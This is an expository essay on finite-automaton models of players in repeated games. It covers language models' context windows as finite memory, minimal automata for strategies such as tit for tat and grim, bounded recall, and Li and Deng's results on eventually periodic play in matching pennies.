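Li and Deng's main example of a player is a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from its weights, which are numbers set in training, and from the text in its context window, which holds at most the latest $K$ tokens. Schuurmans (2023) stated in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model of this kind is equivalent to a finite automaton, and Viriyasuthee (2026) proves it in *Computability of Agentic Systems*. The automaton's state is the contents of the window, and each transition adds the newest token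 and drops the oldest if the window is full.

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^K$ ways to fill the window. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) also allows for empty places, which makes the count $(V+1)^K$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million,

$$V^K = (10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

This is $K \log_2 V$ bits, or about 16.6 million, which is only about 2 megabytes. The model's billions of weights do not count towards this memory because they are part of the rules, like the transition table of a Turing machine. Li and Deng stress that the weights stay fixed during play, but the number of states would be finite even if the weights changed. If a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights kept learning during play, the weights would add 160 billion bits of working memory.

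Most language models draw the next token from a probability distribution. Cui and colleagues treat this as deterministic if the seed is fixed. If the random number generator carries its own state over from one token to the next, that state also counts as part of the agent's memory. With true randomness, the model becomes a finite-state Markov chain, a system whose present state determines only the probabilities of the next one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes text generation in this way. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) extends the idea to a model and the software around it. The software responds deterministically to the model's reply, which may be random. If the whole system has finitely many states, it is a machine with random transitions in Neyman's sense.

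Game theorists had already studied players with a sliding window, under the name of bounded recall. Neyman shows that a player whose action depends on the outcomes of the last $m$ rounds is an automaton with at most $|A|^m$ states, where $|A|$ is the number of possible outcomes of a round. In the prisoner's dilemma this is $4^m$. If recording a round takes ten tokens, a million-token window covers 100,000 rounds, which gives at most $4^{100{,}000}$ states, or about $10^{60{,}206}$, far below $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$. But a language model can also retain information about older rounds by writing a note such as "the opponent defected in round 3" and copying it forward whenever it is about to drop out of the window.

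### Context length and tape length

Li and Wang relate the window directly to the tape of a Turing machine. They consider transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with a fixed number of weights and fixed numerical precision. For problems with a yes-or-no answer and inputs of length $n$, they prove

$$\text{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \text{SPACE}[s(n)], \qquad s(n) \geq n.$$

The left side is the class of problems that such transformers can solve with a window of order $s(n)$ tokens, and the right side is the class that Turing machines can solve with order $s(n)$ tape cells. The transformer may write any number of intermediate tokens before it answers.

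A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the latest $s(n)$ tokens on its tape, and it needs only the same order of extra space to compute the next one. In the other direction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by using its window as the queue of a Post machine, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the end. The queue holds the Turing machine's tape, and the transformer may have to go through all of it to simulate one step, so each step can take order $s(n)$ tokens. Li and Wang's follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), reduces this to order $s(n)^c$, where a large enough network can make $c$ as close to zero as desired.

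A window of $K$ tokens is therefore equivalent to a tape of order $K$ cells, and $V^K$ is the same kind of count as $|\Gamma|^k$. Despite the title of Li and Wang's first paper, no single model with a fixed window can do everything a Turing machine can, because longer inputs need longer windows. Cui and colleagues find similar assumptions in much of the literature on what transformers can compute. They argue that many proofs concern a family of ever larger models, while the systems people use have a fixed window and fixed precision.

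A longer window alone may not be enough either. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it can write out intermediate steps. Its numerical code for a token's position eventually repeats, and very small values in its calculations round to zero. Li and Wang avoid this repetition by adjusting the position code whenever they lengthen the window.

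### Files and tools

The software around the model determines what happens to text that no longer fits in the window. Cui and colleagues compare several arrangements, all with a fixed model.

| Treatment of text | Storage | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Replace older text with a summary | Constant | At most a finite automaton |
| Add one token to a queue for each one removed | As long as the input | A Turing machine with space proportional to the input |
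| Add up to two tokens to the queue for each one removed | Unlimited | A Turing machine |
| Read and write an external memory | Unlimited | A Turing machine |

Several coding assistants summarise earlier text when a conversation becomes too long. A player that does this is still a finite automaton, however many rounds it plays and however good its summaries are. For example, it cannot decide whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. A system with the queue that keeps its length resembles a linear bounded automaton.

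The third row of the table explains an apparent contradiction. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports that language models can carry out any computation without an external memory. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends the claim to models with random weights. A system with finitely many states cannot do this, so its storage must be able to grow. In the 2024 scheme, as Cui and colleagues describe it, the model can add two tokens while the window moves forward by one, so the text waiting outside the window gets longer and serves as storage.

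Schuurmans gave an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an explicit external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine exactly, without changing its weights. Qiao and colleagues design an agent that carries out one Turing machine step per cycle. In each cycle, a transformer decides whether to continue, a transformer works out the step, and simple tools update the memory. They allow the agent memory proportional to the length of the input plus the number of steps. Cui and colleagues add that if the agent can run any Python program, the whole system is universal whatever the model can do, because the tool provides the computational power.

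Viriyasuthee argues that agents gain no computing power from retrieving their own earlier work using labels unless the supply of labels is unlimited, because with finitely many labels, an agent could in principle hold the entire collection in its working memory.

Every physical store an agent uses has a limit, such as the 8 trillion bits of a one-terabyte disk, so the agent is still a finite automaton. The case is less clear for an agent that can rent more storage whenever it runs out. Its memory is still bounded, because the world's supply of disks is finite, but the agent's own design doesn't set that bound.

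### Whether so large a number is informative

Finiteness alone puts almost no limit on how the model with $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ states could play any real game. Without new input, a deterministic version must eventually repeat itself, but this could take up to $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ tokens. A model producing 1,000 tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about $4 \times 10^{20}$. No finite automaton can compare the numbers of defections and cooperations forever, but a 30-digit counter would be large enough for any real game and would fit in at most a few dozen tokens.

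One response is to exclude windows full of gibberish from the count. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates the number of meaningful contexts as about $V b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of tokens that can plausibly come next. If $b$ is 100, the million-token model has around $10^{2{,}000{,}003}$ states instead of $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$. The exponent falls by more than half, but the number is still useless for predicting behaviour.

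The logarithm is more useful because it gives the model's working memory, about 2 megabytes, which can be compared with a disk or with the memory a particular strategy needs. Cui and colleagues also note that the upper limit on the number of states grows exponentially with the workspace, so a larger system may recognise more complicated regular languages, but it can never recognise a non-regular one.

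Memory capacity, even measured in bits, is a poor guide to performance. Qiao and colleagues gave three openly available language models, none among the strongest of 2026, arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response or worked as an agent that did one operation at a time and kept the remaining expression in an outside memory. At 30 operations, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. The expressions take up a tiny part of a context window, so a shortage of states cannot explain the errors in the single responses.

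*ATLAS* (2026) instead derives states from behaviour. It records what an AI agent does on a task, sorts the actions and observations into broad categories with the help of a language model, and infers a compact Markov chain from the results. The chain's states represent differences in what the agent did, whereas $V^K$ counts everything its context window could have held.

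## How many states a strategy needs

The configuration count in Li and Deng's lemma is an upper limit on the number of states a strategy needs, and it can be far too high. A program with 100 tape cells might pass through $10^{33}$ configurations while cooperating in every round, which an automaton can do with one state. The exact number needed depends only on the strategy, so it is the same for every program that carries it out.

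### Histories that call for the same play

The player's own past moves follow from the strategy and the opponent's moves, so a history can be written as a list of the opponent's moves alone. Let $\sigma(h)$ be the action that a strategy $\sigma$ gives after history $h$, and let $hx$ be $h$ followed by the further moves $x$. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$\sigma(hx) = \sigma(h'x) \quad \text{for every finite list } x,$$

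including the empty list. In other words, the player does the same thing now and will go on doing the same thing, whatever the opponent does next. For tit for tat, CCD and DDD are equivalent, because after either of them the player defects and then copies the opponent's moves. CCD and CDC are not equivalent for tit for tat, but they are for grim, which defects forever after both.

The smallest automaton that plays a strategy has one state for each equivalence class of histories. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, used this number of states to measure the strategy's complexity. Neyman states the result about the smallest automaton as a proposition about reduced strategies.

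No automaton can have fewer states than there are classes. If two histories lead an automaton to the same state, it will play identically from then on, so the histories are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states.

An automaton with exactly one state per class also exists, provided that the number of classes is finite. Write $[h]$ for the class of $h$. The initial state is the class of the empty history, and the other parts are

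$$f([h]) = \sigma(h), \qquad g([h], b) = [hb].$$

These definitions must not depend on which member of the class we pick. If $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, the strategy gives the same action after both (this is the case where $x$ is empty). The histories $hb$ and $h'b$ are also equivalent, because following $hb$ with $x$ is the same as following $h$ with $bx$, and likewise for $h'$. So after every history $h$, the automaton is in state $[h]$ and plays $\sigma(h)$.

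Any other automaton of this size that plays the strategy differs only in the names of its states. Computer scientists call this result the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 for automata that accept or reject strings. Accepting corresponds to cooperating, and rejecting to defecting.

Kalai and Stanford's count can be higher than Neyman's because it includes histories in which the player departed from the strategy. Suppose a player always cooperates, but would defect forever if they ever defected by mistake. This strategy has one state by Neyman's count, since the mistake never happens if the player follows the strategy, and two by Kalai and Stanford's. Kalai and Stanford study subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be best replies to one another after every history, including those with such mistakes. To represent in full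 a strategy that responds to the player's own mistakes, an automaton needs to read its own actions as well as the opponent's. Neyman's count is enough for Nash equilibrium, and is used below.

### Merging the states of a given machine

We can minimize an existing machine without comparing infinitely many histories. We first remove the states that the machine can never reach and group the rest by action. If two states in a group lead to different groups after the same input, we separate them, and we repeat this until no group splits. States still together at the end have the same continuation, so one state can replace them. This is Moore's algorithm, whose average running time is the subject of *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009).

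The two-cell machine, which has no input and reaches nine of its 16 configurations, takes four rounds of splitting.

| Round | Groups of configurations |
|---|---|
| Start | {1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9} play C; {2, 5, 7} play D |
| 1 | {1, 4, 6}, {3, 8, 9}, {2, 5, 7} |
| 2 | {1, 4, 6}, {3, 9}, {8}, {2, 7}, {5} |
| 3 | {1, 6}, {4}, {3, 9}, {8}, {2}, {7}, {5} |
| 4 | {1}, {6}, {4}, {3, 9}, {8}, {2}, {7}, {5} |

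In round 1, for example, configurations 1, 4 and 6 separate from 3, 8 and 9 because a defection follows the first three. Configurations 3 and 9 never separate, so the machine needs only eight of the 16 states the formula allows.

### From states to bits

A strategy's memory in bits is the base-2 logarithm of its number of states. Tit for tat has two classes of history, those that end in a defection by the opponent and all the others, so it needs one bit. Grim also needs one bit, to record whether the opponent has ever defected.

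Punishing a defection for $L$ rounds takes $L+1$ states, one for cooperation and one for each round of punishment. Each additional bit doubles the number of states, so a player who stores numbers in binary can keep track of very long punishments with few bits. Punishing for three rounds takes two bits, and punishing for 1,023 rounds takes ten. If the number of states is not a power of two, the player has to round up to a whole number of bits, so three states, which correspond to about 1.58 bits, take two.

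### Counting without a limit

No finite automaton can play the strategy of Chen and colleagues' player, who defects if and only if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. Let $d$ be the number of the opponent's defections minus the number of cooperations, so that the player defects when $d$ is above 0. Two histories with the same $d$ are equivalent, so the player only has to remember $d$.

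Histories with different values of $d$ are never equivalent, because the opponent's further moves can bring the lower value to 0 while the higher one is still positive. Each integer value of $d$ has its own equivalence class, so the strategy needs infinitely many states.

A finite automaton can play an approximation by capping the counter. With a cap of 3, the counter runs from −3 to 3, and a cooperation at −3 or a defection at 3 leaves it unchanged. This takes seven states, which fit in three bits. The automaton plays exactly as the original strategy would until the true difference goes beyond 3 in either direction, after which it does not record the excess.

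The effect on payoffs can be large. Suppose the opponent cooperates for ten rounds, defects for ten and repeats this forever. The player with the unlimited counter always cooperates, because the opponent's defections never outnumber its cooperations. Suppose also that mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. The opponent then averages (20 + 30)/20 = 2.5 per round, and the player averages (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5.

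The capped counter stands at −3 when the defections begin, however many cooperations came before. The player cooperates during the first four defections, then defects for the remaining six rounds of that phase. When the opponent returns to cooperation, the counter stands at 3, and the player defects three more times before cooperating again. Once this pattern has settled, every 20 rounds contain seven of mutual cooperation, six of mutual defection, four in which only the opponent defects and three in which only the player does. With the same payoffs, the opponent averages (14 + 12 − 3)/20 = 1.15 and the player (14 − 4 + 9)/20 = 0.95. The player with less memory does better against this opponent because the cap limits how many defections past cooperation can offset.

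Raising the cap delays the difference between the two strategies, but no finite cap eliminates it. With a cap of 1,000, the counter has 2,001 states and needs 11 bits, and the player forgets nothing until the opponent's cooperations and defections differ by more than 1,000.

### Remembering only the last few rounds

Another way to limit memory is bounded recall, in which a player remembers only the last $m$ rounds. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes bounded recall and finite automata as the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games. Every strategy with bounded recall is a finite automaton, with at most $4^m$ states in the prisoner's dilemma. The converse is false because some automata with very few states implement strategies that require unlimited recall.

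Whether a player can play grim with bounded recall depends on what the player recalls. Neyman distinguishes two definitions. Aumann and Sorin let the player recall only the opponents' actions, while Kalai and Stanford, like Lehrer, include the player's own. If a player of grim recalls only the opponent's actions, no number of rounds is enough, because a single defection may have happened earlier than the player can remember. If the player also recalls its own actions, one round is enough. The player cooperates if both cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. After the opponent's first defection, the player defects, and in every later round it defects again because it recalls its own defection from the round before.

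This trick doesn't work for a player who cooperates except in the round after every second defection by the opponent. That strategy needs three states: one for an even number of defections so far, one for an odd number, and one for the round of punishment. Suppose one opponent defected once, more than $m$ rounds ago, and another has never defected. The player has cooperated with both, so the last $m$ rounds look the same. If each opponent now defects, the player should punish only the first, but a player who recalls only the last $m$ rounds can't tell them apart, however large $m$ is, even if it sees both sides' moves.

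| Strategy | States | Rounds of recall, both players' moves | Rounds of recall, opponent's moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim | 2 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Punish every second defection | 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Punish for three rounds | 4 | 3 | Unlimited |
| Defect if defections outnumber cooperations | Infinitely many | Unlimited | Unlimited |

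The three-round punisher can tell from its own moves when a punishment is over: it has just defected three times in a row. A player who sees only the opponent's moves can't check this. Against an opponent who always defects, such a player remembers nothing but defections, yet it should cooperate in every fourth round.

### Working memory and program size

Ten bits of working memory are enough to distinguish 1,024 states, but not to use every automaton with 1,024 states. The player also needs the automaton's rules, which can take up far more space than the current state.

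To write out an automaton with $m$ states for a game with two actions a side, we list one action and two next states for each state. The action takes one bit and each next state takes $\log_2 m$ bits, so the whole table takes

$$m(1 + 2\log_2 m) = 2m\log_2 m + m$$

bits. For $m = 1{,}024$ this is 21,504 bits, more than two thousand times the working memory. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, gives the corresponding number of machines with $s$ states as $(2s^2)^s$, which for 1,024 states is $2^{21{,}504}$.

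Many of these tables describe the same strategy. Of the 64 tables with two states, for instance, 32 have the same action in both states, and another eight can never leave the initial state. These 40 tables all amount to always cooperating or always defecting. The other 24 each give a different strategy, so two states allow 26 strategies.

In larger tables, most of the duplication comes from how the states are numbered. An automaton that needs all $m$ of its states has $(m-1)!$ tables that differ only in the numbering of the states other than the initial one. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) divides by this factor to get an upper limit on the number of strategies. For 1,024 states, the limit is about $2^{12{,}700}$, so an ideal code would need at most about 12,700 bits to specify a strategy.

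Merging states would not shrink the tables much further. In computer experiments reported in *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011), about 85% of random automata with two inputs and no unreachable states were already as small as possible.

A lower limit on the number of strategies is easy to prove. Suppose a machine has states numbered from 1 to 1,024 and defects only in the last one. Each cooperation by the opponent moves the machine up by one state, until it reaches the last and stays there. Each defection can send it to any state, and we choose the destination separately for every state, which gives $1{,}024^{1{,}024} = 2^{10{,}240}$ possible machines. All of them need the full 1,024 states, because the number of further cooperations before the machine first defects is different in each state. No two of them play the same strategy. If two machines go to different states after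 a defection in state $i$, an opponent can bring them to state $i$ by cooperating, defect once and then cooperate until one machine defects before the other.

Bounded recall allows far fewer strategies with the same ten bits of memory. A player who remembers the last five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible memories. The player chooses a starting memory and an action for each memory, so there are at most $2^{1{,}034}$ strategies. The player cannot choose the transitions, because each new round replaces the oldest one in memory.

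Short programs can also implement only a small share of the machines. O'Connell and Stearns (2003), in *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, point out that a player with $m$ bits of memory, including the program, has at most $2^m$ strategies, because the memory can be filled in only $2^m$ ways. With 1,000 bits, a player can use fewer than one in $2^{9{,}000}$ of the strategies in the family above, although ten bits are enough to track the state in any of them.

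O'Connell and Stearns compare three strategies for matching pennies to argue that the number of states is a very poor measure of complexity. Strategy A shows heads in every $2^{20}$th round and tails in all the others. Strategy B repeats a random list of $2^{20}$ heads and tails. Strategy C shows heads for the first $2^{20}$ rounds and then copies what the opponent did $2^{20}$ rounds earlier.

| Strategy | States | Working memory | Program |
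|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2^{20}$ | 20 bits | Short |
| B | $2^{20}$ | 20 bits | Over a million bits |
| C | $2^{2^{20}}$ | About a million bits | Short |

The number of states a strategy needs depends only on what can change during play. A and B have the same number of states because each only has to keep its place in a cycle of $2^{20}$ rounds, even though a program for B has to contain the whole list and a program for A needs only a counter and one instruction. C needs about as much storage as B but has exponentially more states, because it overwrites part of its record in every round, whereas B never changes its list and could keep it in read-only memory.

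This is why Chen and colleagues add the length of the rules to the stored bits when they measure a player's size. The length of the rules also matters for language models. The model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million has up to $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ states, and a table for an arbitrary automaton of that size would need even more bits than that. Ten billion 16-bit weights hold only 160 billion bits, so no method of training could give the model more than a tiny fraction of the behaviours possible with that many states.

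The reduction therefore shows that every agent with finite memory is an automaton, but it doesn't show that such an agent can implement every automaton of that size. If no automaton with 1,024 states can play a certain strategy, no program with ten bits of working memory can play it, however long the program is. But even if some automaton with 1,024 states provably earns a high payoff, its table may contain thousands of bits with no pattern that a shorter program could exploit.

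## Play without feedback: sequences that end in a repeating block

An automaton that receives no input can only go through its states in a fixed order. Li and Deng build their model of AI agents on this case. Each player chooses an infinite sequence of actions before the game and then plays it without looking at the opponent. If the player's memory is finite, the sequence must end in a block that repeats forever.

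### Why a block must repeat

Take a deterministic automaton with $n$ states and no input, and let $q_t$ be its state in round $t$. The list $q_1, \ldots, q_{n+1}$ has more entries than the automaton has states, so some state must appear in it twice. (Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle.) Let $k$ be the first round in which an earlier state recurs, and let $j$ be the round in which that state first occurred, so that

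$$q_j = q_k, \qquad j < k \le n+1.$$

The next state depends only on the present one, so $q_{j+1} = q_{k+1}$, $q_{j+2} = q_{k+2}$ and so on. From round $j$ onwards, the automaton cycles through the same $k-j$ states, and its outputs repeat with them. The opening part lasts $j-1$ rounds and the block lasts $k-j$, so together they last $k-1$ rounds, which is at most $n$. Li and Deng use this argument to prove that the output is eventually periodic (Theorem A.2).

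For the two-cell machine, which returns to configuration 4 after configuration 9, $j = 4$ and $k = 10$. Its opening part has three rounds and its block has six, and the total of nine equals the number of configurations it reaches. The smallest automaton for the same sequence merges configurations 3 and 9, which shortens the opening part to C, D. The block becomes C, C, D, C, D, C, so the two lengths add up to eight.

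Conversely, an automaton can produce any sequence with an opening part of $p$ rounds followed by a repeating block of $q$ rounds. It can do this with $p+q$ states in a row, with the last one leading back to the start of the block. Finite automata without input therefore produce exactly the eventually periodic sequences.

There are far fewer automata without input than automata that react to an opponent. For a game with two actions per player, *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives an upper bound of $2^{n+1}n$ on the number of $n$-state automata without input. With input, there are $n^{2n+1}2^n$, counting each choice of initial state separately. For ten states, this is at most 20,480 without input and about $10^{24}$ with it.

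### Two automata playing each other

When two automata play each other, each one's output is the other's input. The pair receives no outside input, so the same argument applies to pairs of states. If the automata have $m_1$ and $m_2$ states, the opening part of their joint play and one pass through the cycle that follows together last at most $m_1 \times m_2$ rounds.

Suppose that the machine that punishes for three rounds meets a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

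| Round | Tit for tat | Three-round punisher | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state d, plays D | state c, plays C | 3, −1 |
| 2 | state c, plays C | state p1, plays D | −1, 3 |
| 3 | state d, plays D | state p2, plays D | 0, 0 |
| 4 | state d, plays D | state p3, plays D | 0, 0 |
| 5 | state d, plays D | state c, plays C | 3, −1 |

Round 5 has the same pair of states as round 1, so the cycle is four rounds long, although $2 \times 4 = 8$ pairs are possible. Each player gets 2 per cycle, an average of 1/2 per round.

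Finite automata always have such a long-run average, but players without a limit on memory may not. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates for one round, defects for two, cooperates for four, defects for eight and so on, the second player's average payoff keeps swinging between about 2⅓ and 2⅔.

The limit on the cycle's length can also prevent a player from achieving some payoffs exactly. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes a game with two positions in which a player wants an average of 1 per round but must return to one of the positions infinitely often. The player can achieve this only by leaving ever longer gaps between visits. With $m$ memory states, play settles into a cycle of at most $2m$ rounds, so the gaps cannot keep growing. With enough memory states, the player can still get as close to 1 as desired.

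### Heads, tails and blocks of fixed length

Li and Deng start from a game that two players play once. In its "unfolding", each player commits to an infinite sequence of actions, and the payoff is the long-run average. The fraction of rounds in which an action appears represents its probability in a mixed strategy, so a sequence with one third heads represents a player who shows heads with probability 1/3.

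A player's "rationality level" $\tau$ is the exact length of the repeating block, which may itself consist of repetitions. At level 2, for example, a player may repeat TT and so show tails forever. The opening part can be any length because it does not affect the average.

In an example from matching pennies, player 1, who wins if the coins match, is at level 2 and repeats HT. Player 2 is at level 3 and repeats HTT, so their joint play repeats every six rounds.

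| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each player wins half the time. Player 1 chooses one action for rounds 1, 3 and 5, when player 2 shows H, T and T, and another for rounds 2, 4 and 6, when player 2 shows T, H and T. Tails is the better choice in both cases, so player 1 does best by repeating TT, which raises its share of wins by 1/6, to two thirds. Player 2 cannot gain by changing any of its three choices, because each one meets heads once and tails once.

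At higher levels the possible gain shrinks. If player 1 has a block of 100 with 50 heads, and player 2 has a block of 101 with 50 heads and 51 tails, player 1 can gain only $51/101 - 1/2 = 1/202$ by always showing tails.

The result is different when the players' levels are equal. Suppose both have blocks of length 4, and player 1 repeats HHTT while player 2 repeats HTHT. The coins match in rounds 1 and 4 of each block, so each player wins half the time. But player 1 could win every round by also repeating HTHT, a gain of 1/2, and player 2 could gain as much by repeating TTHH. In general, two blocks of the same length stay aligned, so each player has a block that wins every round against the opponent's. At least one player wins at most half the rounds and so can gain at least 1/2, however long the blocks are.

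### Why slightly different lengths help

Li and Deng's main theorem concerns players whose levels $\tau_1(n)$ and $\tau_2(n)$ grow without bound as $n$ increases. The levels are "almost identical" if the ratio $\tau_1(n)/\tau_2(n)$ tends to 1, so their difference becomes small compared with their size.

For each $n$ the players choose a pair of sequences, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the most that either player could gain by switching to another sequence of the required kind while the other player's sequence stays the same. The players can reach an equilibrium if they can choose the pairs so that $\varepsilon_n$ tends to 0. By Theorem 3.5, players with almost identical levels can do this in every finite two-player game if and only if their levels differ for all large enough $n$. For example, levels of $n$ and $n+1$ meet this condition, but equal levels do not.

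The proof is easiest when the two block lengths, $a$ and $b$, have no common divisor above 1. The joint cycle then has $ab$ rounds. If a pair of positions, one from each player's block, occurred twice in the cycle, the number of rounds between the two occurrences would be a multiple of both $a$ and $b$, and therefore of $ab$. This is impossible because any two rounds in the cycle are fewer than $ab$ rounds apart. There are $ab$ pairs and $ab$ rounds, so each pair occurs exactly once.

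Every action in a player's block thus meets the opponent's entire block. Payoffs are the same as if the opponent drew actions at random with the same frequencies, and no switch can do better than repeating one action forever. Longer blocks can approximate any probabilities more closely, so the players can approach any Nash equilibrium of the original game in both action frequencies and payoffs.

If $a$ and $b$ have a greatest common divisor $g$ above 1, each action meets only every $g$-th action in the opponent's block. With lengths of 1,000 and 1,010, for example, $g$ is 10. If the player with the shorter block alternates heads and tails, every tenth coin shows the same face, so a suitable reply wins every round. Li and Deng avoid this by grouping equal actions together. If the player shows 500 heads and then 500 tails, taking every tenth coin gives 50 of each, whichever coin comes first.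 The opponent can show 505 heads and then 505 tails, and neither player can gain more than 1/202 by switching.

The players can therefore approach an equilibrium in every game if $g$ becomes negligible compared with both lengths. Li and Deng's more general Theorem B.3 shows that this condition is also necessary. Theorem 3.5 follows because $g$ divides the difference between $a$ and $b$. If the lengths differ, $g$ is at most $|a-b|$, which is negligible for almost identical levels. If the lengths are equal, $g$ is the whole length of the block.

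The general theorem suggests that Li and Deng's main result, that "homogeneity" can prevent equilibrium, is more about divisibility. Matching pennies has no equilibrium when the levels are $n$ and $2n$, even though these are far apart. The player with the longer block can win every round by playing the winning reply to the shorter block twice. If that player already does so, the other can win every round by reversing all their coins. Levels of $n$ and $2n+1$ are just as far apart but have no common divisor greater than 1, so the players can reach an equilibrium in every game.

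### Letting players use shorter blocks

All of this assumes that players must use their full block length. Li and Deng also consider players who may choose any length up to their level. Their Theorem 4.4 states that in matching pennies some player can then gain at least 1/3, whatever the levels are.

To see why, suppose that player 1's block is at least as long as player 2's. If player 1 wins less than two thirds of the rounds, player 1 can switch to a block as long as player 2's, match every coin and gain more than 1/3. Otherwise, player 2 wins at most one third of the rounds and can reverse all their coins, which swaps wins and losses and gains at least 1/3. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. In the example with HT and HTT, player 2 could shorten the block to TH and win every round.

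Li and Deng's explanation is that players who may hide their full power become hard to predict. Their proof does not rely on this, because the player who switches knows the opponent's entire sequence and uses a shorter block to stay synchronized with it.

They leave open what happens in games other than matching pennies, and nobody appears to have published a reply or follow-up to their paper by early December 2026. But an older paper they do not cite, *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007), answers part of the question. It studies zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players commit to periodic sequences, and each player's sequence has a maximum period.

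Suppose the maximum is the same for both players. Each can then reply to the other's sequence action by action. Let $\bar v$ be the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 in a single round if player 1 sees player 2's action before choosing, and let $\underline v$ be the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee if player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing. If two sequences give player 1 an average payoff of $v$, player 1 can gain at least $\bar v - v$ by switching, and player 2 can gain at least $v - \underline v$. These bounds add up to $\bar v - \underline v$, so one of the players can gain at least half of that. In matching pennies, $\bar v$ is 1 and $\underline v$ is 0, so one player can gain at least 1/2. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium in every zero-sum game where $\bar v$ is above $\underline v$.

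Renault and colleagues also point out that a single random choice solves the problem. Before the game, each player draws one action at random, using the probabilities that are optimal in the one-round game, and then repeats it forever. In matching pennies, one coin toss decides whether a player shows only heads or only tails. An opponent who has to commit to a sequence without knowing the result wins half the time on average, whichever sequence they choose. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching. The method also works at every level in Li and Deng's model, since a block of any length may consist of one repeated action.

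Their non-existence results therefore hold only if players cannot use even one random bit. They treat the frequencies within a sequence as the only form of mixing, whereas Neyman lets players choose their automata at random. A program with a fixed seed, the pseudo-random case that Li and Deng consider typical, could replace the coin toss if the opponent does not know the seed.

### From memory to block length

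Theorem A.2 gives only an upper limit on the length of the block, since an automaton with $n$ states can produce a block of any length from 1 to $n$. Even a player who remembers only the last $k$ coins they showed can produce a sequence with any period from 1 to $2^k$, according to a known result that Renault and colleagues use. With $k = 3$, a player can repeat the seven-coin block HHHTTHT. Each run of three coins occurs only once in this block, so the last three coins always determine the next.

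Li and Deng justify the exact length by comparing it to an arms race in which everyone has to use all their computing power, but their definition does not require players to do so. A player at level 1,001 may show heads forever, which takes one state, but may not alternate heads and tails, which takes two, because 2 does not divide 1,001. Players with equal memory can also use blocks of different lengths. Two players with ten bits each could use blocks of 1,023 and 1,024, which have no common divisor greater than 1, so the theorem about identical levels does not cover all players with identical computers.

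The version in which players may choose shorter blocks better fits agents limited only by memory. Renault and colleagues show how much extra memory helps in this version of matching pennies when player 2 knows player 1's sequence and replies as well as memory allows. If player 2 remembers at least as many coins as player 1, the share of rounds player 1 can be sure of winning is zero.

One more remembered coin makes a large difference. If player 1 remembers three coins and player 2 two, player 1 can repeat HHHTTHT, which has period 7. Player 2's period is at most 4, and some best reply always has a period that divides the opponent's. Since 7 is prime, that period must be 1, so player 2 can do no better than show tails all the time. Player 1 wins 3/7 of the rounds, the most player 1 can secure. As the number of remembered coins grows, player 1's share approaches 1/2, because an extra coin doubles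 the longest possible period and there is always a prime between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$.

*Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (Hu, 2014) studies repeated zero-sum games between machines that can consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers. When one player's oracle is sufficiently more complex than the other's, the game has an equilibrium in which that player fully exploits the other. Li and Deng's players, whose block lengths differ only slightly, instead approach the ordinary equilibrium payoffs of 1/2 each.

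### What players lose by not reacting

Li and Deng acknowledge that the unfolding game does not model players who adapt to what they observe. O'Connell and Stearns consider a zero-sum game with a fixed number of rounds, in which one player may randomise over only $K$ strategies and the opponent has no such limit. They show that the limited player can do as well as possible without adapting, using strategies that ignore the opponent's moves.

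Lack of feedback greatly lowers players' payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Grim and tit for tat support cooperation because they respond to a defection, which a committed sequence cannot do. Against a committed sequence, defection is better in every round. Constant defection is possible at every level, so the share of rounds with cooperation must shrink to zero in any equilibrium. The outcome is the same as in the game played once, although a two-state automaton that can see the opponent's moves is enough for lasting cooperation.

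Li and Deng argue that committed sequences suit language models because the weights stay fixed while a model generates text. But a model with fixed weights can still read the opponent's latest move in its context window. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models AI agents as players whose choices depend on the actions of the last few rounds and may be random. Such agents still have finitely many memory states, but their joint play need not settle into a fixed cycle.

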